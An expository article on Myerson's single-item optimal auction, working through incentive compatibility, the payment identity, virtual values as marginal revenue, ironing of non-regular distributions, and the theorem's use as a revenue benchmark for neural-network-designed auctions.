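# Myerson's optimal auction: ironed virtual values, estimated value distributions and the benchmarking of learned auctions

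## Selling one item when only the bidders know what it is worth to them

An optimal auction is a set of selling rules that gives the seller the highest possible expected revenue. Finding one is a problem in mechanism design, the branch of economics that starts from a desired outcome and works out rules under which self-interested participants will produce it. *Optimal Auction Design* (Roger Myerson, 1981) solved the problem for a single item. Computer scientists now use the solution as a benchmark when they train neural networks to design auctions, because they can compare what those auctions earn with the most that any auction could earn.

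### The seller's problem

One seller has one item and faces n bidders. Each bidder has a value v, the most they would pay for the item, which only they know. For each bidder, the seller has beliefs about v, given by a distribution F with density f, where F(x) is the probability that v is x or less. The bidders hold the same beliefs about each other. The values are independent, so learning one bidder's value would not change the seller's beliefs about another's. For simplicity, suppose that an unsold item is worth nothing to the seller (Myerson allows any known amount) and that everyone is risk neutral, meaning they care only about average gains and losses.

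The values are also private in the stricter sense that learning one bidder's value would give the others no reason to change what they would pay. In Myerson's example of a painting, other people may not know how much a bidder would enjoy looking at it, or that the bidder has evidence about whether it is an old master or a copy. Rivals would have reason to change what they would pay if they learned of the evidence, but not if they learned of the bidder's taste, so the private-values model covers only taste.

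A seller who wants to maximize revenue needs a distribution over buyers' values because no single price is best against every buyer. Roughgarden (2016), in *Revenue-Maximizing Auctions*, explains this by contrast with a seller who only wants the item to go to someone who values it. With one buyer, that seller can give the item away, which is the best choice whatever the buyer's value. For a seller who wants revenue, a price of 0.6 earns more than a price of 0.3 if the buyer's value is 0.9, but it loses the sale if the value is 0.4. The seller therefore has to weigh these cases by how likely they are, which is why the goal is expected revenue.

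### Auction rules and honest bids

Two functions describe a sealed-bid auction. The allocation rule maps the bids to each bidder's probability of getting the item. These probabilities add up to at most 1, and any remainder is the probability that the seller keeps the item. The payment rule maps the bids to the amount each bidder pays. In a first-price auction, for instance, the highest bidder gets the item and pays their bid, and everyone else pays nothing.

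In a first-price auction, bidders who bid their full value gain nothing by winning. They therefore bid less than their value, and how much less they should bid depends on what they expect the others to do. In 1961, William Vickrey's *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* proposed the second-price auction, or Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder still wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidders then don't need to guess what the others will do.

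Suppose a bidder values the item at 0.7 and the best rival bid is 0.5. An honest bid wins and gains 0.2. Any other bid above 0.5 gives the same result, because the winner pays the best rival bid, while a bid below 0.5 loses the auction and the gain. If the best rival bid is instead 0.8, an honest bid loses and costs nothing, and the bidder could win only by bidding above 0.8 and paying 0.8 for something worth 0.7. An honest bid is therefore never worse than any other, whatever the rivals bid, so the bidder does not need to know their bids. Vickrey counted this as a practical benefit, since bidders could skip studying their competitors "at a considerable saving in mental strain". He also noted that the argument fails if bidders collude and that a seller could slip in a fake bid just under the top one, so he suggested that a trustworthy third party collect the bids.

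An auction is dominant-strategy incentive compatible (DSIC) if bidding one's true value is best whatever the others bid. The second-price auction is DSIC, but the first-price auction is not. A separate requirement, individual rationality (IR), is that no truthful bidder loses money by taking part. The second-price auction also satisfies IR, because the winner never pays more than the winning bid. With a compulsory entry fee of 0.1, it would not, since a bidder with value 0.05 would lose money even by winning at a price of zero.

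There is a weaker form of incentive compatibility, and it is the one Myerson imposes. An auction is Bayesian incentive compatible (BIC) if bidding one's true value is best on average, provided the others do so too. Suppose two bidders have values uniform on [0,1], meaning that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The seller asks for their values, gives the item to whoever reports more, and charges the winner half of the winner's own report. A bidder with value v who reports r beats an honest rival with probability r, and so expects to gain

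r(v − r/2) = rv − r²/2,

which is largest at r = v. Honesty is best on average. But it is not best in every case: a bidder with value 0.8 who somehow knew that the rival had reported 0.2 would report 0.21 and pay 0.105 instead of 0.40. The rule is BIC without being DSIC.

That rule is a first-price auction in which the seller, rather than the bidders, does the shading. Vickrey showed that in a first-price auction among N bidders with uniform values, each does best to bid (N − 1)/N of their true value if the others do the same. With two bidders, each bids half their value. The same person wins and pays the same amount whether the bidders halve their values or the seller does it for them.

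Under the revelation principle, any equilibrium of any auction game, however many rounds, fees and side rules the game has, can be reproduced by an auction in which bidders report their values honestly. An equilibrium is a plan for each bidder from which none would gain by departing alone. To reproduce it, the seller asks each bidder for a value, works out what that bidder would have done in the original game, and carries out the result. If a bidder could gain by lying to the seller, the same bidder could have gained by "lying to himself", as Myerson puts it, in the original game, and the original plans would not have been an equilibrium. The seller therefore only has to search the allocation and payment rules that satisfy BIC and IR. Searching through all possible auction games would be close to hopeless, because nothing limits how elaborate they can be.

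### What the seller earns

Start with the second-price auction and two bidders whose values are uniform on [0,1]. Both bid their values, so the price is the lower of the two. The lower value exceeds x only if both values do, which has probability (1 − x)². The average of a quantity between 0 and 1 is the area under the curve that gives its probability of exceeding x, so expected revenue is

∫₀¹ (1 − x)² dx = 1/3.

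Vickrey's general figure for N such bidders is (N − 1)/(N + 1). He also found that the first-price auction earns the same on average. With two bidders the price is half the higher value, the higher value averages 2/3, and half of that is 1/3 again. Charging the second-highest bid looks generous, but bidders respond by bidding more. (The price does swing more from sale to sale: its variance in the two-bidder second-price auction is four times as large.)

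With a single bidder Vickrey's formula gives zero. There is no second bid, so the item goes for nothing, and the seller needs another approach. As Roughgarden notes, the only truthful ways to sell to one buyer are to name a take-it-or-leave-it price or to draw such a price at random, and a random price can earn no more on average than the best fixed one. If the seller names a price p, the buyer accepts when the value is at least p, so expected revenue is

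p(1 − F(p)).

If the bidder's value is uniform on [0, 1], the expected revenue from a price p is p(1 − p). Its slope, 1 − 2p, is zero at p = 1/2, where revenue reaches its maximum of 1/4. The item sells more often at a price of 0.3 and brings in more per sale at 0.7, but expected revenue is only 0.21 at either price.

Half the time, then, the seller keeps the item, even though it is useless to the seller and the buyer wants it. Selling at 0.2 to a buyer with value 0.4 would leave both better off, but the revenue-maximizing seller refuses. Myerson works the same example on a scale of 0 to 100, with a price of 50 and revenue of 25. He points out that if the seller promised always to sell, the buyer would never admit to valuing the item at more than a tiny amount, and revenue would fall to zero. The seller can charge the higher price only by refusing to sell for less, and buyers have to believe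 that refusal. Riley and Samuelson, in *Optimal Auctions* (1981), observe that a seller left with an unsold item is tempted to lower the price and try again, and that if buyers expect this, they adjust their first bids and the seller earns less.

The same trade-off appears with two bidders. Let the seller add a reserve price r to the second-price auction, so that nobody can buy for less than r. The reserve helps when exactly one value is above it, which has probability 2r(1 − r). The price is then r, where it would have been the losing bidder's value, on average r/2, so the expected gain is r²(1 − r). The reserve hurts when both values are below it. That has probability r², and the seller misses a sale at a price averaging r/3, for an expected loss of r³/3. Revenue is therefore

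1/3 + r² − (4/3)r³,

and it peaks at r = 1/2, where it equals 5/12, or about 0.417. Riley and Samuelson give the same figures, a 25 percent improvement on having no reserve. The best reserve is also the best price for a single buyer, and they prove that this is no accident: when the bidders' values come from one common distribution, the best reserve does not depend on how many bidders there are.

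### Is there anything better?

A second-price auction with a reserve price can earn at most 5/12, but this doesn't rule out a higher revenue from another format. Riley and Samuelson describe a "sad loser" auction in which two bidders each pay 1/4 to enter. The higher bidder wins the item and gets his bid back, while the lower bidder forfeits his. This auction has an equilibrium in which bids grow without limit as a bidder's value approaches 1, and it earns exactly 5/12. A more familiar arrangement, in which one buyer names a price of at least 1/2 and the other has the right to match it, earns only 3/8.

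According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2020), in its background paper for that year's economics prize, a rigorous theory of auctions became possible only after John Nash's work on noncooperative games in 1950 and its extension by Vickrey and John Harsanyi to players with private information. Vickrey was mainly concerned with getting the item to the person who valued it most. The two papers of 1981 were about revenue instead. Riley and Samuelson considered bidders who all draw their values from the same distribution, and auctions that treat the bidders alike and sell, if at all, to the highest bidder. They showed that expected revenue in these auctions depends only on the lowest value at which bidding is worthwhile, which is why the sad loser auction raises the same expected revenue as the second-price auction with its reserve. Myerson let the distributions differ from bidder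 to bidder and did not restrict the auction format.

In Myerson's optimal auction, the seller turns each bidder's value into a "virtual value", which is the value minus a deduction that depends on that bidder's distribution. The seller levels out any stretch where the virtual value falls as the value rises, then sells to the bidder with the highest result if it is positive. For two bidders with uniform values, this is the second-price auction with a reserve of 1/2, so 5/12 is the most that any auction can earn. Although Myerson searched among all BIC auctions, honest bidding is a dominant strategy in the one he found, so the seller loses no revenue by requiring this stronger property.

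With one item, people who train auctions can compare their revenue with a known maximum, which they rarely have elsewhere. *First-Order Bilevel Optimization for Non-truthful Auction Design* (2026) reports revenue of 0.404 for a learned auction with two uniform bidders and one item, about 97 percent of the maximum of 0.417. With two bidders and two items, nobody has a formula for the optimum, so the paper compares its auction with another learned auction, GemNet. GemNet earned more, 0.878 against 0.842, but how far either falls short of the optimum is unknown. For this reason, Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, first checked that their networks could find the best auction in settings where theorists had already worked it out, then turned to settings where no one had.

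## Virtual values and the revenue they measure

Once a seller has decided how each bidder's chance of winning will depend on their value, the need to keep bidding honest almost fully determines what to charge. Myerson uses this fact to work out what a bidder must expect to pay at each value. He then averages that payment over all the values the bidder might have, and the virtual value appears in the result.

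### What honest bidding requires

Take one bidder, whose value lies between a lowest possible value a and a highest possible value b. Let x(v) be the probability of winning after reporting v, averaged over the rivals' values, and let t(v) be the average payment. An honest bidder with value v expects to gain

U(v) = v·x(v) − t(v).

Suppose this bidder reports s instead. They win as often and pay as much as someone whose value really is s, but each win is worth v − s more to them, so they expect to gain U(s) + (v − s)x(s). (This step needs independent values, since otherwise the chance of winning with a report of s would also depend on the bidder's true value.) Honesty is best on average only if, for every pair of values,

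U(v) ≥ U(s) + (v − s)x(s).

Now let v be the higher of the two. The bidder with value s must not want to report v either, which gives a second inequality with s and v swapped. Put together, they are

(v − s)x(s) ≤ U(v) − U(s) ≤ (v − s)x(v).

It follows that x(s) can't exceed x(v). The allocation rule must be monotone, meaning that a higher value never lowers the chance of winning. And as s moves closer to v, the two bounds squeeze together, so the bidder's expected gain must grow at the rate x(v). Adding up this growth from the lowest value gives U(v) = U(a) + ∫ₐᵛ x(s) ds, and since the payment is whatever part of v·x(v) the bidder does not keep,

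t(v) = v·x(v) − ∫ₐᵛ x(s) ds − U(a).

By this payment identity, the allocation rule determines the expected payment at every value, up to the constant U(a), the expected gain of a bidder with the lowest value. Individual rationality holds exactly when U(a) is zero or more, because the expected gain never falls as the value rises.

Myerson also proves the converse, that no bidder can gain by lying if the allocation rule is monotone and the payments satisfy the identity. A bidder with value v who reports a lower value s gets U(s) + (v − s)x(s). Reporting v would give U(s) plus the integral of x from s to v, which is at least (v − s)x(s) because x is nondecreasing. The argument for reporting too high is similar.

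When two bidders draw their values independently and uniformly from [0, 1] and the bidder with the higher value always wins, x(v) = v and the identity gives t(v) = v²/2. A bidder with value 0.8 pays 0.32 on average. In the second-price auction, that bidder wins 80 percent of the time and pays an average of 0.4 when they win. In the first-price auction, they bid 0.4 and win just as often. In an all-pay auction, where losers also pay their bids, they bid 0.32 and always pay it.

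The same argument works for dominant strategies if the rivals' bids are held fixed instead of averaged over. In most auctions, the bidder then loses with a value below some threshold z and wins with a value above it. For a winner, the payment identity gives v − (v − z) = z, so the winner pays the lowest value they could have reported and still won.

### From payments to virtual values

The expected revenue from a bidder is the average of t(v) over the distribution F. Quint (2023), in *Recurring Themes in Auction Theory and Mechanism Design*, describes it as the value that the auction creates minus the part that bidders keep. The part they keep, leaving aside the constant U(a), is

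∫ₐᵇ [ ∫ₐᵛ x(s) ds ] f(v) dv.

For each value v, this expression adds up the chances of winning at every lower value s. The same total results from taking each s in turn and counting x(s) once for every value above it. A bidder's value is above s with probability 1 − F(s), so exchanging the order of integration gives

∫ₐᵇ x(s)(1 − F(s)) ds.

If the seller raises the chance of winning at s, everyone with a value above s must gain as well, because otherwise they would report s. After the exchange, the single integral counts the seller's whole cost from these gains at s.

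All that remains is to rename s as v, multiply and divide by f(v), and subtract the result from the average of v·x(v):

expected payment = ∫ₐᵇ x(v) [ v − (1 − F(v))/f(v) ] f(v) dv − U(a).

The expression in square brackets is the virtual value, φ(v). A seller who maximizes revenue leaves nothing to a bidder with the lowest value, so U(a) = 0. Expected revenue, summed over all bidders, then equals expected virtual surplus. With a single item, this is the expected virtual value of the winner, counted as zero when the seller keeps the item.

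The result holds for every auction in equilibrium, provided bidders with the lowest possible value gain nothing. For a value uniform on [0,1], F(v) = v and f(v) = 1, so φ(v) = v − (1 − v) = 2v − 1. In a second-price auction with two bidders with such values and no reserve, the winner's value averages 2/3. The winner's virtual value therefore averages 2 × 2/3 − 1 = 1/3, which is the revenue Vickrey found by averaging the lower bid. Under the same condition, any other auction with the same winners also earns 1/3 on average, even if its payment rule differs.

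In the virtual value formula, v is the most the seller could collect from a bidder with that value. The deduction, (1 − F(v))/f(v), is the revenue the seller gives up on higher-value buyers by being willing to sell at v. It is large when many buyers have values above v, since they all pay less, and small when many have values close to v, since the seller then makes many extra sales. At the top of the distribution nobody has a higher value, so the deduction is zero and φ(b) = b. Hartline (2013) points out in *Optimal Mechanisms* that the virtual value is negative at a value of zero. The sale brings in nothing, and it lowers the price the seller could have charged if the value had been higher.

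The average virtual value over the whole distribution equals the lowest possible value, a. Quint states this without proof, but the case of a single buyer shows why it holds. A seller who always sells to that buyer has expected revenue equal to the average virtual value, and can charge at most a.

### Marginal revenue

Bulow and Roberts (1989) observed in *The Simple Economics of Optimal Auctions* that most economists found this theory difficult and unlike ordinary price theory. They showed that designing an optimal auction is nearly the same as a standard textbook problem, in which a monopolist sells in several markets and can set a different price in each. Each bidder corresponds to a market, and the probability of selling to that bidder corresponds to the quantity sold.

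Let q = 1 − F(p) be the probability that a bidder accepts a price of p. As p falls from the highest possible value to the lowest, q rises from 0 to 1, which traces out a demand curve. The revenue curve R(q) is the price that sells with probability q, multiplied by q. To raise q slightly, the seller must cut the price by that increase divided by f(p), and the cut applies to all the buyers who would have paid more. The slope of the revenue curve is therefore

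R′(q) = p − (1 − F(p))/f(p) = φ(p).

The virtual value of a bidder with value p is the marginal revenue from selling to that bidder, meaning the change in revenue per unit of added probability of sale when the seller extends sales down to p.

With a uniform value, for example, a price of 0.60 sells with probability 0.40 and earns 0.24. A price of 0.59 sells with probability 0.41. The extra sales bring in 0.01 × 0.59 = 0.0059, but the seller loses 0.01 on each sale that would have happened anyway, or 0.40 × 0.01 = 0.0040 in expectation. The net gain is 0.0019, or 0.19 per unit of extra probability, and this ratio approaches φ(0.6) = 0.2 as the price cut shrinks. Cutting the price from 0.40 to 0.39 loses 0.0021, because the extra sales bring in less than the seller gives up on buyers who would have paid 0.40.

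An exponential distribution with mean μ has F(v) = 1 − e^(−v/μ). Its density is (1 − F(v))/μ, so the deduction is μ at every value and φ(v) = v − μ. The best price for a single buyer is μ, which the buyer accepts about 37 percent of the time. The table gives points on the revenue curves for a uniform value and for an exponential value with mean 1. Brown University's *Posted-Price Mechanisms* (2023) plots both curves in full.

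| Probability of sale q | Uniform: price | Revenue R(q) | Virtual value | Exponential: price | Revenue R(q) | Virtual value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.80 | 2.30 | 0.230 | 1.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.188 | 0.50 | 1.39 | 0.347 | 0.39 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.347 | −0.31 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.188 | −0.50 | 0.29 | 0.216 | −0.71 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.090 | −0.80 | 0.11 | 0.095 | −0.89 |

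The uniform curve is a symmetrical arch that peaks at q = 1/2. The exponential curve climbs more steeply, peaks at q = 0.37, where revenue is 0.368, and then falls slowly. In both cases, revenue rises while the virtual value is positive and falls once it is negative.

### Regular distributions and the optimal auction

A distribution is regular if its virtual value never falls as the value rises. Since a higher value corresponds to a lower q, a distribution is regular exactly when its revenue curve is concave, so that each equal increase in the probability of sale adds no more revenue than the one before. Myerson's own definition is slightly stricter and requires the virtual value to keep rising. Hartline lists the uniform, normal and exponential distributions as regular.

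The equal-revenue distribution, F(v) = 1 − 1/v for values above 1, is a borderline case of regularity. A price p above 1 sells with probability 1/p, so the seller earns 1 on average at any such price. The revenue curve is therefore flat, and the virtual value is zero at every value. *Query-Sample Tradeoffs for Revenue Maximization* (2026) uses this example to separate regularity from a stronger property, a monotone hazard rate, which requires that f(v)/(1 − F(v)) never fall. With a monotone hazard rate, the deduction never grows as the value rises, so the virtual value rises at least as fast as the value. The equal-revenue distribution lacks this property because its deduction is v, which grows with the value.

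Regularity makes the seller's problem easy to solve. Revenue is the average virtual value of the winner, so the seller earns the most by choosing the bidder with the highest virtual value for each combination of values, or keeping the item if every virtual value is negative. This rule must also be monotone, meaning that raising a bidder's value can't make them lose. It is monotone if the distributions are regular, because a bidder's virtual value then never falls as their value rises. If the virtual value does fall somewhere, bidders could sometimes improve their chances by reporting less than their value, so the seller must iron the virtual values first.

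The payment follows from the threshold argument. The winner pays the value at which their virtual value would equal the highest rival virtual value or zero, whichever is larger. Bulow and Roberts call this a "second marginal revenue auction", by analogy with the second-price auction. Bidding truthfully is a dominant strategy in both auctions for the same reason.

### Two bidders with the same distribution

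If the bidders' values share one regular distribution, so that the virtual value φ rises with value, the bidder with the highest value also has the highest virtual value. The optimal auction is then a second-price auction with a reserve price equal to the value at which φ is zero.

For two bidders uniform on [0,1], virtual values give the revenue at any reserve r in one step. The item goes to the higher value, m, as long as m is at least r. The higher of two uniform values has density 2m, and its virtual value is 2m − 1, so expected revenue is

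∫ᵣ¹ (2m − 1)·2m dm = 1/3 + r² − (4/3)r³,

the same formula that came from weighing the gains and losses of a reserve price. Virtual values also explain why it peaks at r = 1/2, with revenue of 5/12. A seller who starts with a reserve of 1 and lowers it adds sales with positive virtual values until the reserve reaches 1/2. Every sale added after that has a negative one.

With three bidders, the density of the highest value changes to 3m², but its virtual value is still 2m − 1, so the best reserve is still 1/2. Hartline gives an intuitive reason why the best reserve doesn't depend on the number of bidders. If at least one rival bids above the reserve, the reserve has no effect on the price. If none does, the seller is in the same position as with a single buyer. But the reserve adds less revenue with three bidders, because at least one rival is more likely to bid above it. It raises revenue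 from 0.500 to 0.531, about 6 percent, compared with 25 percent for two bidders.

### Two bidders with different distributions

Now let bidder 1's value be uniform on [0,1] and bidder 2's uniform on [0,2], an example that Hartline also uses. For bidder 2, F(v) = v/2 and f(v) = 1/2, so the virtual values are

φ₁(v) = 2v − 1 and φ₂(v) = 2v − 2.

Bidder 1's virtual value is zero at 1/2 and bidder 2's is zero at 1, so these are their reserve prices. When both bidders' values exceed their reserves, bidder 2 wins only if their value is more than 1/2 above bidder 1's.

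Suppose bidder 1 values the item at 0.8 and bidder 2 values it at 1.2. Their virtual values are 0.6 and 0.4, so bidder 1 wins despite having the lower value. Bidder 1 pays 0.7, the value at which its virtual value would equal bidder 2's, since 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4.

In this case the seller would have earned more from an ordinary second-price auction, which would have sold the item to bidder 2 for 0.8. The handicap is worthwhile because it raises expected revenue across bidder 2's possible values. With bidder 1's value fixed at 0.8, bidder 2 never pays more than 0.8 in the second-price auction, and expected revenue is 0.64. In the optimal auction bidder 2 has to pay 1.3 to win, which happens 35 percent of the time, and expected revenue is about 0.80.

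Averaged over both bidders' values, the optimal auction earns 31/48, or about 0.646. A second-price auction without a reserve earns 0.417, and the best single reserve price for both bidders, 0.75, raises this to 0.557. Much of the remaining gain comes from charging each bidder a different price. A seller who offers the item to bidder 2 for 1 and, if bidder 2 refuses, to bidder 1 for 1/2 earns 0.625.

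Bulow and Roberts give a more extreme example, in which A's value is uniform between 0 and 10 and B's is uniform between 10 and 30, so B always values the item more. In an ordinary ascending auction, B always wins and pays the price at which A drops out, which averages 5. A minimum bid of 15 raises expected revenue to 11.25. The optimal auction earns about 12.08 by selling to A almost one time in five. For instance, if A's value is 8 and B's is 17, their marginal revenues are 6 and 4, and A gets the item for 7.

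Virtual values can also be used to compare the revenue of auctions that are not optimal. When bidders' distributions differ, first-price and second-price auctions can have different winners. As Quint explains, the stronger bidder in a first-price auction shades more, so the weaker one sometimes wins with a lower value. The difference in revenue comes entirely from these cases. The first-price auction earns more exactly when the weaker bidder's virtual value is higher, on average, in these cases.

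### Virtual values, bids, profits and prices

The seller calculates a virtual value from a bidder's honest report and that bidder's own value distribution, and no bidder submits it. Like a shaded bid in a first-price auction, it is usually lower than the value, but the bidder chooses how much to shade, and that choice depends on the competition. Suppose values are uniform on [0, 1]. In a first-price auction, a bidder with value 0.8 bids 0.40 against one rival and 0.72 against nine, while their virtual value is 0.6 in both cases. A bidder with value 0.3 has a virtual value of −0.4, which could not be a bid because it is negative.

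A bidder's virtual value can differ from both the bidder's profit and the seller's receipts in a particular sale. In the example with values 0.8 and 1.2, the winner has a virtual value of 0.6 but pays 0.7 and gains 0.1. Payments and virtual values agree only on average. *Preliminary notes on auction design* (2008), lecture notes signed "kcb", illustrates this with a single buyer whose value is uniform between 0 and 1. The buyer pays 1/2 whenever their value is above 1/2, and the virtual values in those cases range from 0 to 1, with an average of 1/2.

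A reserve price, fixed before the auction, is the value at which a bidder's virtual value is zero. Subtracting the reserve price from a bidder's value does not generally give the virtual value. For a bidder whose value of 0.8 is drawn from a uniform distribution on [0, 1], the subtraction gives 0.3, but the virtual value is 0.6. The two are equal for an exponential distribution, because the amount deducted from the value to get the virtual value is always the mean, which is also the reserve price.

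### Why the optimal auction can be inefficient

An auction is efficient if the item always ends up with whoever values it most, whether that is a bidder or the seller. The optimal auction can be inefficient because it may leave the item unsold or sell it to the wrong bidder. If two bidders' values are uniform on [0,1] and [0,2], the seller keeps the item when both values are below their reserves, which happens a quarter of the time. The bidder with the lower value wins an eighth of the time.

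Both failures arise because the seller ranks bidders by marginal revenue, while an efficient auction ranks them by value. Myerson notes that with uniform values the optimal auction discriminates against bidders whose values could be higher, which discourages them from understating values near the top of their range. With this handicap, a bidder 2 with value 1.8 pays between 1 and 1.5. Without it, bidder 2 would never pay more than 1, because bidder 1 never bids more than that. The seller accepts some bad outcomes when bidder 2's value is moderate in order to charge these higher prices when it is high.

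A bidder can therefore lose because the seller expects them to have a higher value. A bidder with a value of 0.9 has a good chance of winning if the seller believes their value is uniform on [0,1]. If the seller believes it is uniform on [0,2], the reserve price is 1, so the bidder can't win. Bulow and Roberts compare this to a monopolist who responds to higher demand by selling less.

Selling to a bidder who doesn't value the item most also creates an opportunity for resale. If bidder 1 pays 0.7 for an item they value at 0.8, they could offer it to bidder 2, who would pay up to 1.2. Bidders who expected such a deal would take it into account when bidding, and the calculation of the optimal auction would no longer hold. Bulow and Roberts therefore point out that the calculation depends on a ban on resale, just as a monopolist can charge different prices in different markets only if customers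 in the cheaper market can't resell to customers in the others.

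## Ironing virtual values that fall as the value rises

If a bidder's virtual value falls anywhere as their value rises, the seller has to level out that stretch before ranking the bidders. Economists call this ironing. According to kcb, Mussa and Rosen had used the word for a related problem in 1978.

### When a higher value lowers the chance of winning

Suppose a bidder's value is 3, 4 or 8, each with probability 1/3. A finite list of values has no density, so the virtual value needs a slightly different formula. Cai and Saxena (2021), in *99% Revenue with Constant Enhanced Competition*, use

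φ(v) = v − (v⁺ − v)(1 − F(v))/f(v),

where v⁺ is the next value up the list and f(v) is the probability of v itself. The highest value is its own virtual value. The result is again a marginal revenue, now for a price cut from v⁺ to v.

For the three values, this gives

φ(8) = 8, φ(4) = 4 − 4 × 1 = 0, φ(3) = 3 − 1 × 2 = 1.

Cutting the price from 8 to 4 loses so much revenue from buyers with value 8 that the extra sales produce no net gain. The further cut from 4 to 3 is small enough that the extra sales make up for the lower price.

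Suppose two such bidders compete, and the seller always picks the one with the higher virtual value and breaks ties with a coin toss. A bidder with value 3 beats a rival with value 4, ties with a rival with value 3 and loses to a rival with value 8, so they win half the time. A bidder with value 4 can win only by tying with another 4 and winning the toss, which happens with probability 1/6.

No payment rule can make bidders report their true values here. Reporting 3 instead of 4 adds 1/3 to the chance of winning, which is worth 1 to a bidder with value 3 and 4/3 to a bidder with value 4. The extra charge for reporting 3 would have to be at most 1, or bidders with value 3 would report 4. It would also have to be at least 4/3, or bidders with value 4 would report 3.

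The seller must therefore find the best monotone allocation rule. This is harder because the choice of winner for one pair of values now restricts the choice for others. Ironing makes the problem easy again by replacing the virtual values with numbers that never fall as the value rises, so the seller can again pick the highest number each time.

In the example, the ironed virtual values are 0.5, 0.5 and 8, which keep the average over the levelled stretch unchanged. kcb describes two other obvious candidates, neither of which is correct. The lowest non-falling function that stays above the virtual values gives 1, 1 and 8, and the highest one that stays below them gives 0, 0 and 8.

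### Building the ironed virtual value

That average has to weight each value by its probability, so the construction works with quantiles instead of values:

1. Replace each value v by its quantile q, the probability that the bidder's value is at least v. Here 8 becomes 1/3, 4 becomes 2/3 and 3 becomes 1.
2. Plot the revenue curve R(q). Prices of 8, 4 and 3 earn 8/3, 8/3 and 3. Straight lines join these points, starting from zero revenue at q = 0, and their slopes are the virtual values 8, 0 and 1.
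3. Draw the concave hull R̄(q), the lowest concave curve that never goes below R(q). It has the shape of a string pulled tight over the top of the graph. In the example it runs straight from the point for price 8 to the point for price 3, and passes above the point for price 4 at a height of 17/6.
4. Read off the slope of the hull, which is 8 up to q = 1/3 and 1/2 from there to q = 1.
5. Go back from quantiles to values. The value 8 gets 8, while 4 and 3 both get 0.5.

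Brown University's *Non-regular Distributions & Ironing* (2025) defines the ironed curve in the same way. Myerson gets the same slopes by instead measuring quantiles from the lowest value, adding up the virtual values from there and taking the highest convex curve that never exceeds the running total.

The hull shows what a seller can earn from one buyer by choosing prices at random. To sell with probability 2/3, the seller can charge 4 and earn 8/3, or about 2.67. If the seller instead tosses a coin to choose between prices of 3 and 8, the probability of sale is still 2/3, but the seller earns 17/6, or about 2.83. Chawla, Hartline and colleagues (2009), in *Multi-parameter Mechanism Design and Sequential Posted Pricing*, prove that in general, for any probability of sale, the seller needs at most two prices, which are the two ends of an ironed stretch.

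If the seller has no target for how often the item sells, a fixed price is still enough for a single buyer, because the highest point of the hull always lies on the revenue curve. In the example, that price is 3.

Myerson interprets the ironed virtual value as a "priority level", the highest value the seller could place on the item and still be willing to sell it to that bidder if there were no others. If the item is worth v₀ to the seller, a price of 3 brings an expected net gain of 3 − v₀, and a price of 8 brings (8 − v₀)/3. These are equal at v₀ = 0.5, so the seller charges 3 below that point and 8 above it. A price of 4 is never best. Bidders with values 3 and 4 therefore both buy when v₀ is below 0.5 and are both priced out when it is above 0.5, so they share one priority level.

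### Why no auction can earn more

Take one bidder in any BIC auction, and let y(q) be their average chance of winning when their value has quantile q. High values have low quantiles, so y never rises as q rises. The expected revenue from this bidder is at most

∫₀¹ R′(q) y(q) dq,

which is the bidder's expected virtual surplus written in quantiles. Replacing R′ with the slope of the hull gives the ironed virtual surplus. Integration by parts shows how far apart the two are:

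∫₀¹ [R̄′(q) − R′(q)] y(q) dq = ∫₀¹ [R̄(q) − R(q)] · [−y′(q)] dq.

The boundary terms are zero because the hull and the curve meet at q = 0 and q = 1. (If y falls in steps, each drop takes the place of −y′.) The right-hand side can't be negative, since the hull never goes below the curve and y never rises, so the ironed virtual surplus is at least as large as the revenue. *Optimal Mechanism Design and Money Burning* (Hartline and Roughgarden, 2008) proves that the two are equal if and only if the chance of winning is constant wherever the hull lies above the curve.

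Random prices also explain this formula. A monotone rule treats each bidder as if it were offering them a take-it-or-leave-it price drawn at random, with density −y′(q) at quantile q. Revenue is the average height of the revenue curve at those prices, and ironed virtual surplus is the average height of the hull at the same prices. The two differ only if the rule sometimes draws a price where the curve lies below the hull.

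For instance, suppose the item goes to the higher-value bidder of the two, with a coin toss for ties. A bidder with value 3, 4 or 8 then wins with probability 1/6, 1/2 or 5/6, respectively. This probability drops by 1/3 between value 4 and value 3, at the quantile 2/3, where the hull is 1/6 above the curve. The seller's virtual surplus from each bidder is therefore 1/3 × 1/6 = 1/18 less than the ironed virtual surplus.

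For any combination of values, the ironed virtual surplus can't exceed the highest ironed virtual value, or zero if all are negative. The average of this maximum is an upper bound on the revenue of every BIC auction. A seller reaches the bound by selling to the bidder with the highest ironed virtual value and keeping the item if all are negative. This rule is monotone because ironed virtual values never fall as values rise, and it treats all values within a levelled stretch alike, so its revenue equals its ironed virtual surplus.

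The argument applies to each bidder separately, so it isn't limited to single-item auctions. Chawla and colleagues state the result for any setting in which each buyer has one value for being served and the seller can serve only certain groups of buyers.

The seller can't break ties within an ironed stretch in favor of the higher value, because the chance of winning would then rise inside the stretch and revenue would fall. This restriction applies only where the hull lies above the revenue curve. If the revenue curve is itself straight, as with the equal-revenue distribution, virtual values are equal without ironing, and the seller may favor the higher value without losing revenue.

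### Myerson's theorem

The theorem concerns n risk-neutral bidders with independent values. Bidder i's value has a continuous, positive density on a finite interval from aᵢ to bᵢ, and the item is worth v₀ to the seller. Write φ̄ᵢ for bidder i's ironed virtual value. For each list of reports v = (v₁, …, vₙ), let M be the set of bidders whose ironed virtual value is the highest of all and is at least v₀. The auction works as follows:

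- Each bidder in M wins with probability 1/|M|, where |M| is the number of bidders in M. If M is empty, the seller keeps the item.
- Bidder i pays, on average over any coin toss, vᵢ·xᵢ(v) − ∫ xᵢ(s, v₋ᵢ) ds, where the integral runs from aᵢ to vᵢ. Here xᵢ is bidder i's probability of winning and v₋ᵢ stands for the other bidders' reports.

Myerson proves that no auction satisfying BIC and IR gives the seller a higher expected payoff than this one. (His version also lets bidders revise their values by a fixed amount when they learn a rival's value, which adds a term to the payment.) If the item is worth nothing to the seller, the payoff is revenue. If every distribution is regular, ironing changes nothing and the theorem reduces to the rule of selling to the bidder with the highest virtual value.

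The auction satisfies DSIC, a stronger requirement than BIC. For any fixed reports by the others, raising vᵢ never lowers bidder i's chance of winning, and the payment formula holds for those reports, not just on average. The theorem covers every BIC auction, so even a first-price auction can't earn more in equilibrium, as Yang Cai (2014) points out in *Myerson's Optimal Auction*.

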